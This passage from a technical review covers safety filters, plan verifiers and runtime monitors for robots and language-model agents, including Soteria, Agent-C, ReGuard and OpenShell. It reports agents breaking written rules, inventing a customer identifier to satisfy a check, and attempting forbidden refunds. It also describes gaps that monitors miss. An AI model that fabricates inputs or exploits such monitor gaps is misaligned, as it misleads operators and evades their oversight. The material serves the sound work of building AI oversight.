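Nakamura and colleagues first tested the method on a simulated car that had to avoid a round obstacle. The filter received only an image and the car's heading. The car's physics is simple enough for a grid program to compute the right answer for every state, so the team could check the learned safety values against it. The filter scored 0.984 on F1, a measure that combines both kinds of error and equals 1 for a perfect result. A filter that knew the car's exact position scored 0.987. The image-based filter judged about 1.4% of the unsafe states to be safe. Its fallback policy avoided the obstacle from 240 of the 250 starting states where this was possible, compared with 246 for the filter that knew the position. There is no equivalent score for the experiment with the bag of Skittles, because nobody can compute its true unsafe region.

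In the second test, a simulated arm had to lift a green block from between two red ones. It could push and tilt the red blocks but not knock them over. In one 28-step recording of a failed run, the safety value turned negative at step 14, as the blocks began to tip. The classifier detected the failure only at the last step, when they were lying flat. Over 50 trials, the filter reduced the share of runs with a toppled block from 36% to 20% and raised the success rate from 64% to 80%. The team also tried a method that estimates the risk of failure and blocks any action whose risk is above a set limit. With a limit of 0.1, blocks still fell in 28% of runs. Halving the limit reduced this to 22%, but the arm then failed to finish the task in 70% of runs.

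To get a policy that would keep attempting something dangerous on the real arm, the team trained one on 100 demonstrations in which a person lifted the bag by its closed end, with the opening sealed so that nothing could fall out. Given an open bag, this policy spilled sweets in 11 of 15 runs without the filter and 4 of 15 with it, a reduction of 63.6%. Three of the four spills with the filter lost a single sweet, while the policy without it often lost about 85% of the bag's contents. A well-trained policy dropped one sweet in 15 runs both with and without the filter, so the filter did not hinder it. The sample is small and the first policy was deliberately bad, so the reduction might be very different for an ordinary robot.

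This filter does nothing until the last moment and then takes over completely, which can disrupt the task. *How to Train Your Latent Control Barrier Function* (Nakamura, 2025) describes a filter that adjusts actions more smoothly. It doubled the task-completion rate compared with switching control abruptly.

### Language-model agents and the outcomes of their actions

In *From Refusal to Recovery*, a paper for the 2026 conference of the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI, Pandya, Bland and colleagues (2025) apply the same discounted equation to agents that act by producing text. Most programs that guard such agents classify the text and block whatever looks harmful, and Pandya and colleagues object to both steps.

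Their first objection is that the text alone often doesn't show whether an action is harmful. Whether "steer left" is good advice or fatal depends on the road, and an ordinary purchase does harm if it leaves the user unable to pay the rent. They therefore define failure by its outcome. For a shopping agent, the forbidden set could contain every state where the user's bank balance is below a month's living costs, and the margin would be the balance minus those costs. This definition covers any sequence of purchases that takes the balance below that level, even if each purchase looks harmless.

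Their other objection is that blocking an action doesn't always make the situation safe. In customer-service tasks, a wrongly blocked action may just leave a request unfinished. But if a car is heading for an obstacle and its agent refuses to steer, the car crashes. Doing nothing also has consequences, and a safety value can rate it like any other action.

The ReGuard filter is a small language model with one billion parameters, fine-tuned from Meta's Llama 3.2. It reads a text description of the situation and computes a safety value for each token (a word or part of a word) that could come next. If the agent's proposed action has a value of zero or less, ReGuard substitutes its own action. Unlike the robot filter, ReGuard learned in simulators that gave the true outcome of each action, and its designers wrote the margins by hand. It therefore didn't have to learn what counts as a failure,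 only how to compute a safety value from a text description.

**Driving.** The agent steers a simulated car past two obstacles, choosing left, right or straight ahead every half second. Pandya and colleagues first let each model do all the steering:

| Model choosing the steering | Reached the goal safely | Failed |
|---|---|---|
| Small network given the exact state | 85.2% | 13.2% |
| ReGuard | 77.3% | 18.8% |
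| Llama trained on another model's ratings of single actions | 44.4% | 55.6% |
| GPT-5 with minimal reasoning | 39.5% | 59.4% |
| GPT-4o | 31.7% | 68.2% |

The GPT models had no training on this task, and both are now old, so the comparison is weak evidence about current models. ReGuard's training equation also had an extra term for reaching the goal, which helps explain its success rate.

ReGuard overestimated how often its fallback policy could recover. It correctly approved 99% of the actions from which the policy could keep the car safe, but it also approved 44% of the actions from which the policy then failed.

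The team then used ReGuard to filter the actions of three Llama models of different sizes, and it gave the highest success rate with all three. For comparison, they trained a version of Llama Guard, a text classifier, to predict whether the next action would cause a crash. Llama Guard had the lowest failure rate, but only because the simulation ended whenever it raised an alarm, as though a moving car could stop instantly, and the cars reached their goal no more often than without it. Pairing Llama Guard with a good recovery policy hardly helped, because Llama Guard detected crashes only one step ahead, when the car often had no room left to turn.

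In the online shopping task, the agent starts with up to ten items in a cart and can remove at most five before checkout, when the total must be no more than $50. Failure can become certain well before checkout. For example, a cart with seven $12 items and two removals left will still total $60. ReGuard succeeded with seven of eight starting carts. Without special training, GPT-4o also succeeded with seven, and the three Llama models succeeded with four or five. A difference of two or three carts is weak evidence, and the task can be solved simply by removing the most expensive items. The result still shows that a small model can learn to plan several removals ahead from the text of a web page.

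**Driver assistance.** Here the filter can only write a sentence of advice to the driver, which is simulated by another language model. When the filter gave advice only at moments it judged dangerous, the driver's failure rate fell from 54.7% to 25.4%. A second simulated driver followed advice only when it sounded urgent and otherwise did the opposite. Its failure rate fell from 67.8% to 57.1%. Because the filter's prompt already contained the correct steering action, these figures measure its persuasiveness more than its judgement.

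Pandya and colleagues offer no formal guarantee. They also point out that many kinds of agent have no simulator that reliably reports harmful outcomes.

### What the model leaves out or gets wrong

Even a sound check depends on an accurate world model, and a learned world model always contains some errors. Nakamura and colleagues say that even an exact solution to their equation would ensure only that the robot tries its hardest to avoid failure as its model represents it. In practice, the classifier and the learned safety value add further errors.

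The encoder may discard details that determine whether a state is safe. *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models* (2026) points out that a safe state and an unsafe one can have the same latent state, and the filter then has to treat them alike. For example, if the encoder loses the difference between a sealed bag and an open one, the filter must either allow both to be lifted by the closed end or forbid both. A better classifier can't recover the missing detail, so some designs use the safety labels when training the world model, or add a second encoder trained only on those labels.

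Even if the encoder keeps the right details, the predictions can be wrong. Nakamura and colleagues tested the sweets filter on bags it had not been trained on. It prevented spills with green and purple Skittles bags, and with a black cloth on the table. It failed with two kinds of M&M's, whose bags are stiffer. The team suspects that the encoder encoded the new bags as similar to the old ones, but that the world model could not predict how they would move.

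Gaps in the training data can make a filter too cautious or too confident. When the team trained the simulated car's world model on recordings with no right turns, the filter classified states as unsafe if only a right turn could save the car. Seo and colleagues show the more dangerous error, overconfidence, with a car that had to avoid a rectangular area it never entered in the training data. The world model predicted that if the car drove in, it would jump to a safe place elsewhere. Reinforcement learning makes such errors worse because it searches for the actions with the highest predicted safety, including those that lead to falsely predicted escapes.

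### Treating unfamiliar situations as failures

Seo and colleagues' solution is to add unfamiliar situations to the forbidden set. They train several extra networks (five for the robot arm) to predict the next latent state, each starting from different random settings. The networks tend to agree on situations like those in the training data and to disagree elsewhere. Each network predicts a range of possible outcomes, and the team measures disagreement as

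*u* = (spread of all the predictions combined) − (average spread of each network's prediction)

If all five networks predict the same wide range of outcomes, perhaps because a falling block could bounce anywhere, the two terms are equal and *u* is zero. If each network predicts a narrow range but the ranges differ, *u* is large. So *u* measures lack of knowledge rather than ordinary randomness. A situation counts as a failure if the classifier labels it one or if *u* is above a limit. The robot then uses the safety value to steer away from unfamiliar situations in advance, just as it does with known failures.

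The networks evaluate each state together with the action taken in it, because checking only whether the predicted state looks familiar would miss cases like the jumping car. In that example, the predicted state was ordinary, and only the step leading to it was strange.

The team sets the limit using recordings held back from training. In one of their tasks, there is at least a 95% chance that no more than 5% of the steps in a new recording from the same source will exceed the limit. This guarantee bounds false alarms, but not how many dangerous situations the filter will miss.

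In a simulated task, an arm had to pull the middle block out of a stack of three without dropping the top one. Seo and colleagues ran it from 1,000 starting positions:

| Filter | Succeeded | Failed | Did not finish | Actions replaced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 58% | 41% | 1% | 0% |
| Without the uncertainty measure | 68% | 30% | 1% | 7% |
| With the uncertainty measure | 72% | 20% | 8% | 38% |

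They also tested the filters on a real robot arm playing Jenga, a game in which players pull blocks from a tower without toppling it. They took 50 recorded sequences of movements that had brought the tower down and replayed them through each filter. The tower fell in 8% of the replays with the filter that used the uncertainty measure and 82% with the one that didn't.

More data can substitute for the uncertainty measure. In a test with the simulated car, the data combined 1,000 recordings of careful driving with some of random driving. With 50 random recordings, the uncertainty measure raised the safety value's accuracy (averaged over safe and unsafe states) from 84% to 93%. With 500, accuracy reached 97% with or without the measure.

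When even the fallback policy's action is too unfamiliar, Seo and colleagues propose that the robot halt and ask a person for help. This works for an arm playing Jenga, but for a moving car it brings back the problem with refusing to act.

The networks' predictions can also agree and still be wrong. In *When World Models Lie*, Cao and Bansal (2026) added a slippery area to a simulated car's surroundings that made the car travel one and a half times as fast as in the training data. The networks' disagreement stayed low, and the car hit an obstacle. Their own filter compares each prediction with the camera images that follow. When recent predictions have been inaccurate, it checks a wider range of latent states around the next prediction and uses the lowest safety value among them.

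Cao and Bansal compared four filters in 480 runs on a real arm that throws a tomato from a dustpan into a bin. In one test, where the world model received camera images that were ten steps old, their filter prevented twice as many failed throws as the next best. In a simulated task with similar disturbances, Seo and colleagues' filter had the fewest failures, but the robot often stalled. Cao and Bansal's method has to observe an error before it can react, so it may not help if the first bad prediction leads straight to an accident. They give a statistical bound on how often prediction errors fall outside the range they consider, but no guarantee of safety.

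Agents that use software tools may allow a stronger guarantee, because their calls are separate events that a system can log. *Controller-Agnostic Runtime Safety Certificates for Tool-Using AI Agents via Data-Driven Robust Reachability* (2026) uses logged data to compute an upper bound on the risk of irreversible harm. The bound holds, at a confidence level the user chooses, for any agent that runs behind the filter, so a company could replace the language model without repeating this work. However, someone still has to write part of the world model by hand, listing the possible outcomes of each call and choosing facts about the state that are sufficient to predict what comes next.

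### Choosing what to forbid at run time

The filters described so far have a fixed forbidden set, and changing it means computing a new safety value. A household robot might need to keep crumbs out of one corner of a table today and sweep them into that corner tomorrow. *AnySafe* (Agrawal, Seo and colleagues, 2025) lets the user specify the outcome to avoid with a picture.

Their margin measures how much the current latent state differs from the picture's. Raw latent states worked poorly for this comparison, so the team trained another network to convert them into a form in which similar failures lie close together. During training, they picked random images from the recordings and treated each one as the forbidden outcome, so that a single learned safety value could handle many of them. They set the limit for "too similar" using pairs of images that people would consider the same failure.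 Users can make the filter more cautious by changing this limit, without retraining.

On a simulated car, the adaptable filter was almost as accurate as one trained for a single obstacle, at 94.2% compared with 96.5%, again averaged over safe and unsafe states. But it classified 8.2% of unsafe states as safe, twice as many as the single-obstacle filter. Its fallback policy kept the car safe for 92.4% of the starting states, compared with 90.8% for the single-obstacle filter. Without the extra network, the adaptable filter's accuracy fell to 75.5%.

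The team also used the adaptable filter on a real robot arm sweeping chocolates across a table. They compared it with three fixed filters, each trained to protect one region. When the picture showed chocolates between two of these regions, only the adaptable filter detected the danger.

A picture doesn't specify which of its features are forbidden. For the sweeping task, Agrawal and colleagues specified them by training the comparison network on the objects' positions. A user who wanted to forbid broken chocolates would need a network trained on different labels. The method also handles only pictures like those in the world model's training data. *Towards General Language-Conditioned Latent Safety Filters* (2026) presents a filter that lets users state the constraint in words instead. The filter generalises to some constraints outside its training data, but doesn't guarantee that the robot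 will obey them.

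## Customer-service agents whose plans are verified before any action

A customer-service agent acts by calling tools, which are functions such as "look up this reservation" or "cancel it". A system can log each call, so a checker can tell what the agent has done without camera images. The company has also written down much of what it forbids. Soteria, the verifier from the earlier example of an airline rule about flown flights, takes advantage of both. Before the agent calls any tool, it has to write its plan in a formal language, and Soteria tries to prove that the plan can't break a rule.

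### A cancellation plan with a missing step

He and colleagues give each tool a contract with a precondition, which the inputs must meet, and a postcondition, which the result must meet. For example, a payment tool's precondition might be that the amount is positive, and its postcondition might be that the tool returns a confirmation number.

A contract covers one call at a time, but most written rules, such as the one about checking for flown flights before a cancellation, relate several calls. A language model drafts the contracts and formal rules from the company's documents, and people then correct the drafts.

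Suppose a customer asks to cancel reservation RES123, and the agent writes this plan:

1. Look up the reservation.
2. Work out how many hours ago the customer booked it.
3. If the answer is 24 or less, go to step 4. Otherwise, refuse and stop.
4. Cancel the reservation.

The plan applies the airline's 24-hour rule correctly, but it never checks for flown flights.

Soteria represents the plan as a guarded transition system, a graph whose nodes are stages of the procedure and whose arrows are tool calls or decisions. A guard is a condition on the data collected so far, such as "24 hours or less", and the agent may follow an arrow only if its guard holds. A plan can also call ready-made sub-plans for standard procedures. For "cancel my reservation and refund me", the agent only has to join a cancellation sub-plan to a refund sub-plan. Each sub-plan has its own contract and proof, so the checker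 treats it like a single tool.

### Three checks before the first call

Soteria works forward through the plan and keeps track of what must be true at each stage. When it follows an arrow, it adds the arrow's guard and the postcondition of any tool called:

known at the next stage = known here ∧ guard ∧ postcondition

If several arrows lead to the same stage, it joins their conditions with "or". It then uses these conditions to check three things.

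- *Contracts.* What is known at a stage must imply the precondition of any tool that the agent calls there.
- *Progress.* Some possible data must lead to each stage, and whatever the data, at least one guard must let the agent continue. If the guards in the example were "under 24" and "over 24", a booking made exactly 24 hours ago would leave the agent stuck.
- *Written rules.* Every possible run of the plan must satisfy every rule.

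The cancellation plan breaks the rules because, when it ends, Soteria's log of calls contains a cancellation but no check for flown flights. Soteria tests the rules only at the plan's final stages, including those where the agent refuses. It can still detect a cancellation made before the check because the log numbers every call.

The agent then receives an error message naming the broken rule and writes a new plan. It can retry up to eight times. If no plan passes every check, the agent uses the one that came closest, along with a warning about the rules that remain unproved.

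### The same rejection, worked backward

Regression from the forbidden outcome gives the same result. As before, let S mean that a clear check is on record and C that the agent has cancelled. A run of this plan breaks the rule if it ends in C ∧ ¬S. Let *h* be the number of hours since the booking.

1. Cancelling makes C true, so the danger condition before step 4 is ¬S.
2. Before the decision in step 3, the condition is (*h* ≤ 24 ∧ ¬S) ∨ (*h* > 24 ∧ C ∧ ¬S), with one part for each branch.
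3. Step 2 can return any number of hours, and one bad outcome is enough. If *h* is 12, the condition becomes ¬S. A larger number gives C ∧ ¬S, which ¬S already covers. So the condition before step 2 is ¬S.
4. Looking up the reservation changes neither fact, so ¬S is also the condition for the whole plan.

The plan can therefore break the rule whenever no clear check is on record at the start, which is normally the case. The condition also shows that the plan needs to check the result after the lookup and refuse unless it is clear. A plan that does both will pass, as the earlier example did.

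Soteria's own verifier also works partly backward. Soteria translates the plan into a program for Dafny, an automatic program verifier that runs two other programs, Boogie and Z3. *Formally Validating a Practical Verification Condition Generator (extended version)* (Parthasarathy, Müller and Summers, 2021) describes how Boogie simplifies a program, then turns it into a logical formula based on its weakest precondition, the least demanding condition on the starting state that rules out every failure. The weakest precondition is the negation of the danger condition, so for the faulty cancellation plan it is S.

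The calculation has three basic rules. An *assert* statement is something the verifier must prove, such as a written rule. An *assume* statement is something it may take for granted, such as a guard on the branch it is following. *Q* is whatever must hold afterwards:

wp(assert *P*, *Q*) = *P* ∧ *Q*

wp(assume *P*, *Q*) = *P* ⇒ *Q*

wp(*A* then *B*, *Q*) = wp(*A*, wp(*B*, *Q*))

In *Weakest-Precondition of Unstructured Programs*, Barnett and Leino divide programs with branches into blocks. A block is safe if its own statements succeed and leave every possible next block safe. The condition for each block therefore comes from the blocks after it, as in regression.

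Soteria carries facts forward through the plan, while Boogie builds its formula backward from the end. Z3 then searches, in no fixed direction, for values that would make the formula false. Grigore, Charles and colleagues point out in *Strongest Postcondition of Unstructured Programs* that a forward calculation can also produce the formula once the program has been simplified. For a plan without loops, the direction affects how the formula is built but not which plans are safe.

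### The runtime monitor

A verified plan doesn't guarantee safe behaviour, because the language model that carries it out may depart from it. Soteria therefore also has a runtime monitor. Before each call, the monitor checks the tool's precondition, adds the proposed call to the record of calls so far, and tests the rules on the extended record. This is equivalent to regressing each rule through one call. The check takes almost no time, because the monitor only looks up recorded values and doesn't need Z3.

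After the call, the monitor compares the result with the tool's postcondition. If they don't match, the contract was wrong, so the proof can't be trusted and Soteria stops the agent. Some rules require a later action, such as reading a file back after writing it. The monitor can test these only when the task ends.

The agent sees its plan as a flowchart that shrinks as results come in. If the monitor blocks a call, the flowchart shows what the agent can do instead. The agent may make calls outside the plan if they break no rule. For example, if a customer asks it to cancel RES123 and also look up RES456, the lookup goes through even if the plan didn't include it. Soteria also has a strict mode that blocks every call outside the plan, including that harmless lookup.

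### Results on 207 tasks

He and colleagues tested Soteria on 50 airline tasks and 114 retail tasks with simulated customers, and on 43 tasks from the Toolathlon benchmark involving files, documents and terminal commands. They wrote 98 formal rules in total. They compared Soteria with an unguarded agent and three existing safeguards. NeMo Guardrails uses a language model to judge each call, while AgentSpec and Agent Behavioral Contracts check calls against formal conditions.

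The table shows the share of tasks that the agent completed without breaking a rule. The first figure in each cell is for the best of the four alternatives, and the second is for Soteria.

| Model | Airline | Retail | Toolathlon |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 50% → 60% | 20% → 35% | 2% → 12% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 36% → 62% | 39% → 46% | 2% → 16% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 30% → 70% | 32% → 56% | 5% → 9% |
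| Claude Opus 4.6 | 56% → 88% | 47% → 90% | 12% → 19% |

With Soteria, no agent broke any of the formal rules, whereas every alternative allowed violations with every model on every benchmark. But the monitor enforces the same rules that the evaluation checks, so this result mainly confirms that the monitor works as designed. The team also corrected some wrongly formalised rules and added missing ones while auditing the results.

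The success rates are less certain than the violation counts, since most come from a single run. He and colleagues repeated the airline test five times with GPT-5.4-mini, allowing only three retries per plan to save money. Soteria averaged 50.8% and AgentSpec 48.0%. Their confidence intervals overlapped, so Soteria's advantage in that setting might be due to chance.

On Toolathlon, two models completed fewer tasks when Soteria enforced the rules. Opus's completion rate fell from 30% to 19%, and Haiku's fell from 16% to 9%. Without Soteria, Opus broke a rule in more than half of the tasks it completed.

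In the customer-service tasks, Soteria cost between 1.7 and 6.7 times as much as the unguarded agent, because it writes a new plan each time the customer replies. An airline task with Opus cost $0.80 with Soteria and $0.32 without it. Soteria was cheaper than the unguarded agent with all four models on Toolathlon tasks, which need only one plan, because the agents wasted fewer steps.

### How much the plan contributes

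To see which parts of Soteria matter, He and colleagues added them one at a time and measured success on the airline tasks. Success again means completing the task without breaking a rule.

| Parts in use | GPT-5.4-mini: violations | GPT-5.4-mini: success | Gemini 3 Flash: violations | Gemini 3 Flash: success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unverified plan | 13 | 44% | 27 | 32% |
| Plus verification | 10 | 46% | 24 | 32% |
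| Plus sub-plans | 12 | 50% | 22 | 38% |
| Plus runtime monitor | 0 | 60% | 0 | 62% |

Verifying the plans removed only three violations with each model, so nearly all the improvement in safety came from the monitor. Unproved plans probably don't explain the remaining violations, because in a separate test with GPT-5.4-mini, 65 of 68 plans passed every check when the agent could use sub-plans, compared with 38 of 60 when it couldn't. Most of the remaining violations presumably happened because the agent departed from a correct plan.

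The monitor didn't make the agents less useful either. Gemini completed 62% of the tasks both before and after the team added it. More than a third of the completed tasks involved a violation before the monitor was added, and none did afterwards.

The clearest benefit of a plan is that the agent knows what to do next. In the retail tasks, the unguarded Opus agent often collected all the information it needed and then failed to act. In one case, a customer wanted to exchange an item, and the agent made 11 calls to look up the customer, order and product before passing the customer to a human. The unguarded agent made the required change in only 57% of the tasks that needed one, compared with all of them when it used Soteria.

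A plan also helps enforce rules about what must happen later. A monitor can block a file from being overwritten before the agent has read it, but it can't make the agent read the file back afterwards. A verifier can require every successful route through the plan to include this step.

The experiment doesn't show how much verification adds once the monitor is running, because the team never tested the monitor with an unverified plan. That combination might do almost as well as a verified plan with the monitor, since giving the unguarded agent an unverified plan without the monitor raised success from 34% to 44% with GPT-5.4-mini and from 28% to 32% with Gemini.

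### When blocking doesn't lead to safe completion

Sah, Sah and colleagues (2026) found in *The Verifier Tax* that blocking helped much less. They ran two small open models on an earlier version of the airline and retail tasks. A second copy of the same model judged each call before it ran. In one setup, the judge's instructions included the company's rules. If the judge rejected a call, the agent could try again, up to three attempts in all.

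With the GPT-OSS-20B model in retail, this verifier caught 94% of the calls that broke a rule. Yet the agents completed fewer than 5% of tasks safely in most settings:

| Model and tasks | Completed, no verifier | Completed safely, no verifier | Completed, with verifier | Completed safely, with verifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B, airline | 22.7% | 0.0% | 23.3% | 0.0% |
| GPT-OSS-20B, retail | 21.2% | 0.0% | 21.5% | 0.6% |
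| GLM-4-9B, airline | 28.7% | 0.7% | 25.3% | 4.7% |
| GLM-4-9B, retail | 4.9% | 2.6% | 5.5% | 2.9% |

These figures show that blocking rarely turned an unsafe attempt into a safe success. They don't show that blocking destroyed safe work, since there was hardly any to begin with. The agents also used 2.0 to 2.8 times as many tokens with a verifier, which is the "tax" in the title.

The most common violation in retail was making up an identifier. In one task, a customer didn't want to share personal details and asked for another way to verify their identity. The agent searched for "John Doe" with the postcode 12345, and the retail system accepted it. The task counted as complete, but the agent had never identified the customer.

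An audit found made-up identifiers in 93.7% of GPT-OSS-20B's retail runs, and the paper doesn't explain how this fits with a verifier that caught 94% of violations. The verifier may not have recognised these cases as violations, since it judged the text of each call and didn't track where the identifiers came from. Soteria tracks where values come from, but its listed retail rules have a similar gap. They require a call that identifies the customer before any change, but don't require the name in that call to have come from the customer, so the "John Doe" search would satisfy them.

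After three rejections, the system let the last attempt through. This affected only 28 runs, so it doesn't explain the results. In those runs, the verifier gave the same reason each time and the agent kept making the same mistake. Sah and colleagues suggest that a verifier should offer the agent a way forward when it rejects a call, which Soteria's flowchart does.

The survey *Toward Safe LLM Agents* rates the certainty of the evidence for the verifier tax as "Very Low" because it comes from one study that nobody has repeated. The study also used small models, and larger ones may recover better from a blocked call.

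### Choosing a permitted call instead

In *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents*, Kamath, Zhang and colleagues (2025) describe Agent-C, a monitor designed to check each call while the language model is still writing it. When the monitor rejects a forbidden call, it tries to get a permitted one from the agent.

1. The model writes the name of a tool and its inputs.
2. Agent-C looks up any facts that the rules need, such as who placed the order.
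3. It asks Z3 whether the calls so far, together with the new one, could still be part of a session that obeys every rule.
4. If so, the call runs. If not, Agent-C deletes the call and the model writes another.

Deleting part of an answer requires access to the model's internal probabilities. With commercial models that don't provide that access, Agent-C requests a whole new answer instead. If the model runs out of attempts, Agent-C records an error and no forbidden call runs.

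The question in step 3 resembles the test for the unsafe region, because Agent-C rejects a call only if no continuation could satisfy the rules. If a rule requires the agent to close every file it opens, the agent may open a file, since it could still close it later. However, Z3 checks only which calls the rules allow, and has no world model to predict whether closing the file will work.

In one test, a customer demanded a refund to a PayPal account for an order paid for by credit card. Claude Sonnet 4.5's instructions allowed refunds only to the original payment method or a gift card, but it tried to make the refund anyway. With Agent-C, it refused and passed the case to a human.

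Like Soteria, Agent-C prevented every violation of its formal rules. It also usually increased the share of tasks that agents completed without a violation:

| Model | Retail, unguarded | Retail, with Agent-C | Airline, unguarded | Airline, with Agent-C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 11% | 42% | 12% | 39% |
| Qwen3-32B | 26% | 53% | 17% | 36% |
| GPT-5 | 71% | 74% | 38% | 43% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 77% | 80% | 42% | 44% |

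The smaller models gained most because they had broken the most rules. Agent-C didn't win every comparison, as AgentSpec reached 39% with Qwen3-32B on airline tasks. The Qwen3-8B result shows that a small model can often recover when a monitor rejects its calls, so model size alone can't explain the verifier tax. The two studies used different verifiers and definitions of a violation, and either difference could account for much of the gap.

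Rewriting only the rejected part of an answer also helped Qwen3-8B, which completed 42% of retail tasks this way, compared with 37% when it had to start again each time. Agent-C increased Qwen3-32B's average time on an ordinary task from 333 to 480 seconds.

Agent-C has no overall plan, so an agent could take a series of permitted steps and end up unable to finish the task. Soteria's plan is meant to prevent this. He et al. didn't test Agent-C, so there is no direct evidence on which approach works better.

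### Plans written in ordinary language

Soteria's agents must write their plans in a formal language. In *Bridging LLM Planning Agents and Formal Methods*, Ramani, Tawosi and colleagues (2025) tried to verify plans written in English. They asked a language model to turn each plan into a formal model, with a variable for each fact and a numbered stage for each action. They then used NuSMV, a model checker, to test whether the plan reached its goal. They didn't test whether it avoided harm, but the same method can check safety rules.

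They compared the results with the language model's own opinion of each plan:

| Model | Accuracy with NuSMV | Plans NuSMV could not process | Accuracy of the model's own opinion |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 95.9% | 6.9% | 99.6% |
| GPT-4o | 52.1% | 34.6% | 80.4% |

The first column leaves out the plans that NuSMV could not process. If those plans are counted as errors, GPT-5's accuracy falls to about 89%. Either way, the formal method was less accurate than simply asking the model, and with GPT-5 it took three times as long.

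Most of GPT-5's errors with NuSMV were rejections of valid plans, and 99.4% of the method's approvals were correct. But some formal models passed without fully reflecting what the original plan meant, so NuSMV had verified a different plan. Soteria avoids this problem because the agent carries out the same plan that the verifier checked. It still needs a correct translation of the company's rules, which the report covers later.

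### Limits on what the proof covers

Longer plans may be harder to verify, because each further yes-or-no decision can double the number of possible routes. The plans in He and colleagues' test of sub-plans had a median of only eight stages. Barnett and Leino's method keeps the formula proportional to the length of the simplified program, but Z3 may still have to consider many combinations. Soteria gives the verifier ten seconds per stage, and any rule it can't prove in that time remains unproved. Soteria also rejects plans that return to an earlier stage, so an agent can't plan to "keep trying until a seat becomes available". Boogie can handle loops in ordinary programs, but someone has to supply a condition that stays true on every pass.

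The proof assumes that every tool behaves as its contract describes. The monitor can detect a result that contradicts a contract, but only after the tool has run, and it can't detect a side effect that doesn't appear in the result. Other people and programs may also change the tools' data, though Kamath and colleagues assume that nothing else does so while Agent-C is checking it. At a real airline, a flight could depart between the check and the cancellation, just as the clean-up job could delete a volume between two of the storage agent's moves.

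Soteria's rules cover only what appears in its record of tool calls. To support rules that require the customer's consent, Kamath and colleagues added a tool that the agent calls to record that the customer has agreed. Because the agent makes this call itself, Agent-C can't tell whether the customer actually agreed.

Soteria writes and verifies a new plan after each reply from the customer. As He and colleagues describe it, every proof starts with an empty log. If the agent checked for flown flights before asking the customer to confirm, a new plan that begins with the cancellation would fail verification because the log omits that check, even though the plan is harmless. The monitor would allow the cancellation because its record covers the whole conversation. The monitor can also protect an agent that improvises without a plan, but there will be no advance proof that the agent's next steps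 can lead to a permitted result.

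## Permission rules that limit what an agent can reach

An agent that improvises has no plan to verify, but its operator can still check what it is permitted to do. The checker searches for any combination of permitted actions that could lead to a forbidden outcome. If there is none, every plan using only permitted actions will avoid that outcome, including plans nobody has thought of and plans an attacker has tricked the agent into following.

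The backward reachable set contains the states from which an agent could reach a forbidden outcome. If the agent's starting state is in that set, the remedy is to take away one of the agent's actions, which operators usually do with permission rules. Computer scientists were studying such rules in the 1970s for people sharing a computer.

### Whether a right can leak

In *Protection in Operating Systems* (1976), Michael Harrison, Walter Ruzzo and Jeffrey Ullman described a computer's permissions as a table called the access matrix. It has a row for each subject (a user or a running program) and a column for each object, such as a file. Subjects also count as objects, so they have columns too. Each cell lists the rights a subject has over an object, such as "read" or "own".

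Subjects change the table by running commands. A command checks for certain rights and, if they are present, makes one or more changes, such as adding or removing a right, or creating or deleting a subject or object. A command for sharing might be "if A owns file F, add 'read' to B's cell for F".

A right leaks if a command adds it to a cell that did not contain it before. The safety question is whether any sequence of commands, starting from a given table, can leak a given right. Owners often share files on purpose, so the three researchers suggested removing trusted subjects from the table before asking the question.

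They proved that no program can answer it correctly for every system. Their proof makes the table imitate a Turing machine, a simple theoretical computer that reads and writes symbols on an unlimited tape:

1. Each square of the tape has its own subject. A right that the subject holds over itself records the symbol on that square.
2. Another right links each subject to the subject for the next square, which keeps the squares in order.
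3. A further right marks the square that the machine is reading and records the machine's internal state.
4. Each of the machine's instructions becomes a command that tests for the old symbol and state and replaces them with the new ones. When the machine needs more tape, a command creates a new subject.

The right that represents the machine's final state leaks exactly when the machine halts. A program that could always detect leaks could therefore determine whether any given Turing machine halts, which Alan Turing proved impossible in 1936.

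This doesn't rule out a proof about a particular system. Trying longer and longer sequences of commands will find any leak that exists, but the search may never end if there isn't one. The question becomes decidable if the commands are restricted enough:

- *Nothing new.* If no command can create a subject or object, there are only finitely many possible tables. The number can still be huge. Ten rows, ten columns and five rights allow 2⁵⁰⁰ tables, and the problem is PSPACE-complete, like planning.
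- *One change per command.* Harrison, Ruzzo and Ullman gave a procedure that always finishes for these systems. Commands test only whether rights are present, so removing a right never helps to cause a leak, and the shortest leak can't be longer than a known limit. But such a system can't create a file and make someone its owner in a single command.
- *Take-grant systems.* These have a small fixed set of commands for passing rights along. Lipton and Snyder (1977), in *A Linear Time Algorithm for Deciding Subject Security*, showed how to answer the question in time proportional to the size of the system.

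The operator can go further and prevent an AI agent from changing any permissions. The checker then only has to work out what the agent can reach with the rights it already has. If the agent can create helpers and give them rights, or edit its own rules, the harder problem returns.

### Three rules and a solver

NVIDIA's *OpenShell* runs agents under rules they can't change. Each agent works in a sandbox, a closed-off environment with limited access to files and networks. A supervisor program outside the agent checks the agent's outgoing requests. For some types of traffic, the supervisor can allow reads but block writes through the same interface.

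OpenShell denies access by default, blocking anything that no rule permits. This makes proofs easier, because the rules are a complete list of what the agent may do. If OpenShell allowed everything that no rule forbade, a proof would have to cover tools and websites that the rules' author had never heard of.

OpenShell's "policy prover" checks the permission rules themselves. The operator sets a boundary, for example that data can't leave the sandbox or that the agent can't write through access meant only for reading. NVIDIA says the prover can either show that the modelled permissions stay within the boundary or identify a specific action that exceeds it. According to *Policy Prover*, a third-party guide, the prover translates the rules into constraints for Z3, the solver Soteria also uses, and checks whether any values satisfy a dangerous property.

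Z3 is an SMT (satisfiability modulo theories) solver. It looks for values that make a formula true, using "theories", which are rules for handling numbers, text and other kinds of data.

Suppose a company grades its files 0 (published), 1 (routine), 2 (internal) or 3 (personal data). Files graded 2 or 3 must never leave the company. It has three permission rules:

1. The agent may read files up to grade 3.
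2. The agent may copy files that it has read into a shared folder, up to grade 2.
3. The newsletter program may send any file in the shared folder to outside addresses.

Let *n* be a file's grade. R means the agent has read the file, C that it has copied the file into the folder, M that the newsletter program has mailed it, and D that the agent has sent it outside directly. Assume that only the agent puts files in the folder. The first four lines below describe what is possible, and the last describes the forbidden outcome. The arrow means "only if".

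R ⇒ *n* ≤ 3

C ⇒ R ∧ *n* ≤ 2

M ⇒ C

¬D

(D ∨ M) ∧ *n* ≥ 2

The fourth line comes from default denial, since no rule lets the agent send files outside. The solver looks for values that satisfy all five lines at once. One part of it handles the true-or-false choices and another handles the numbers:

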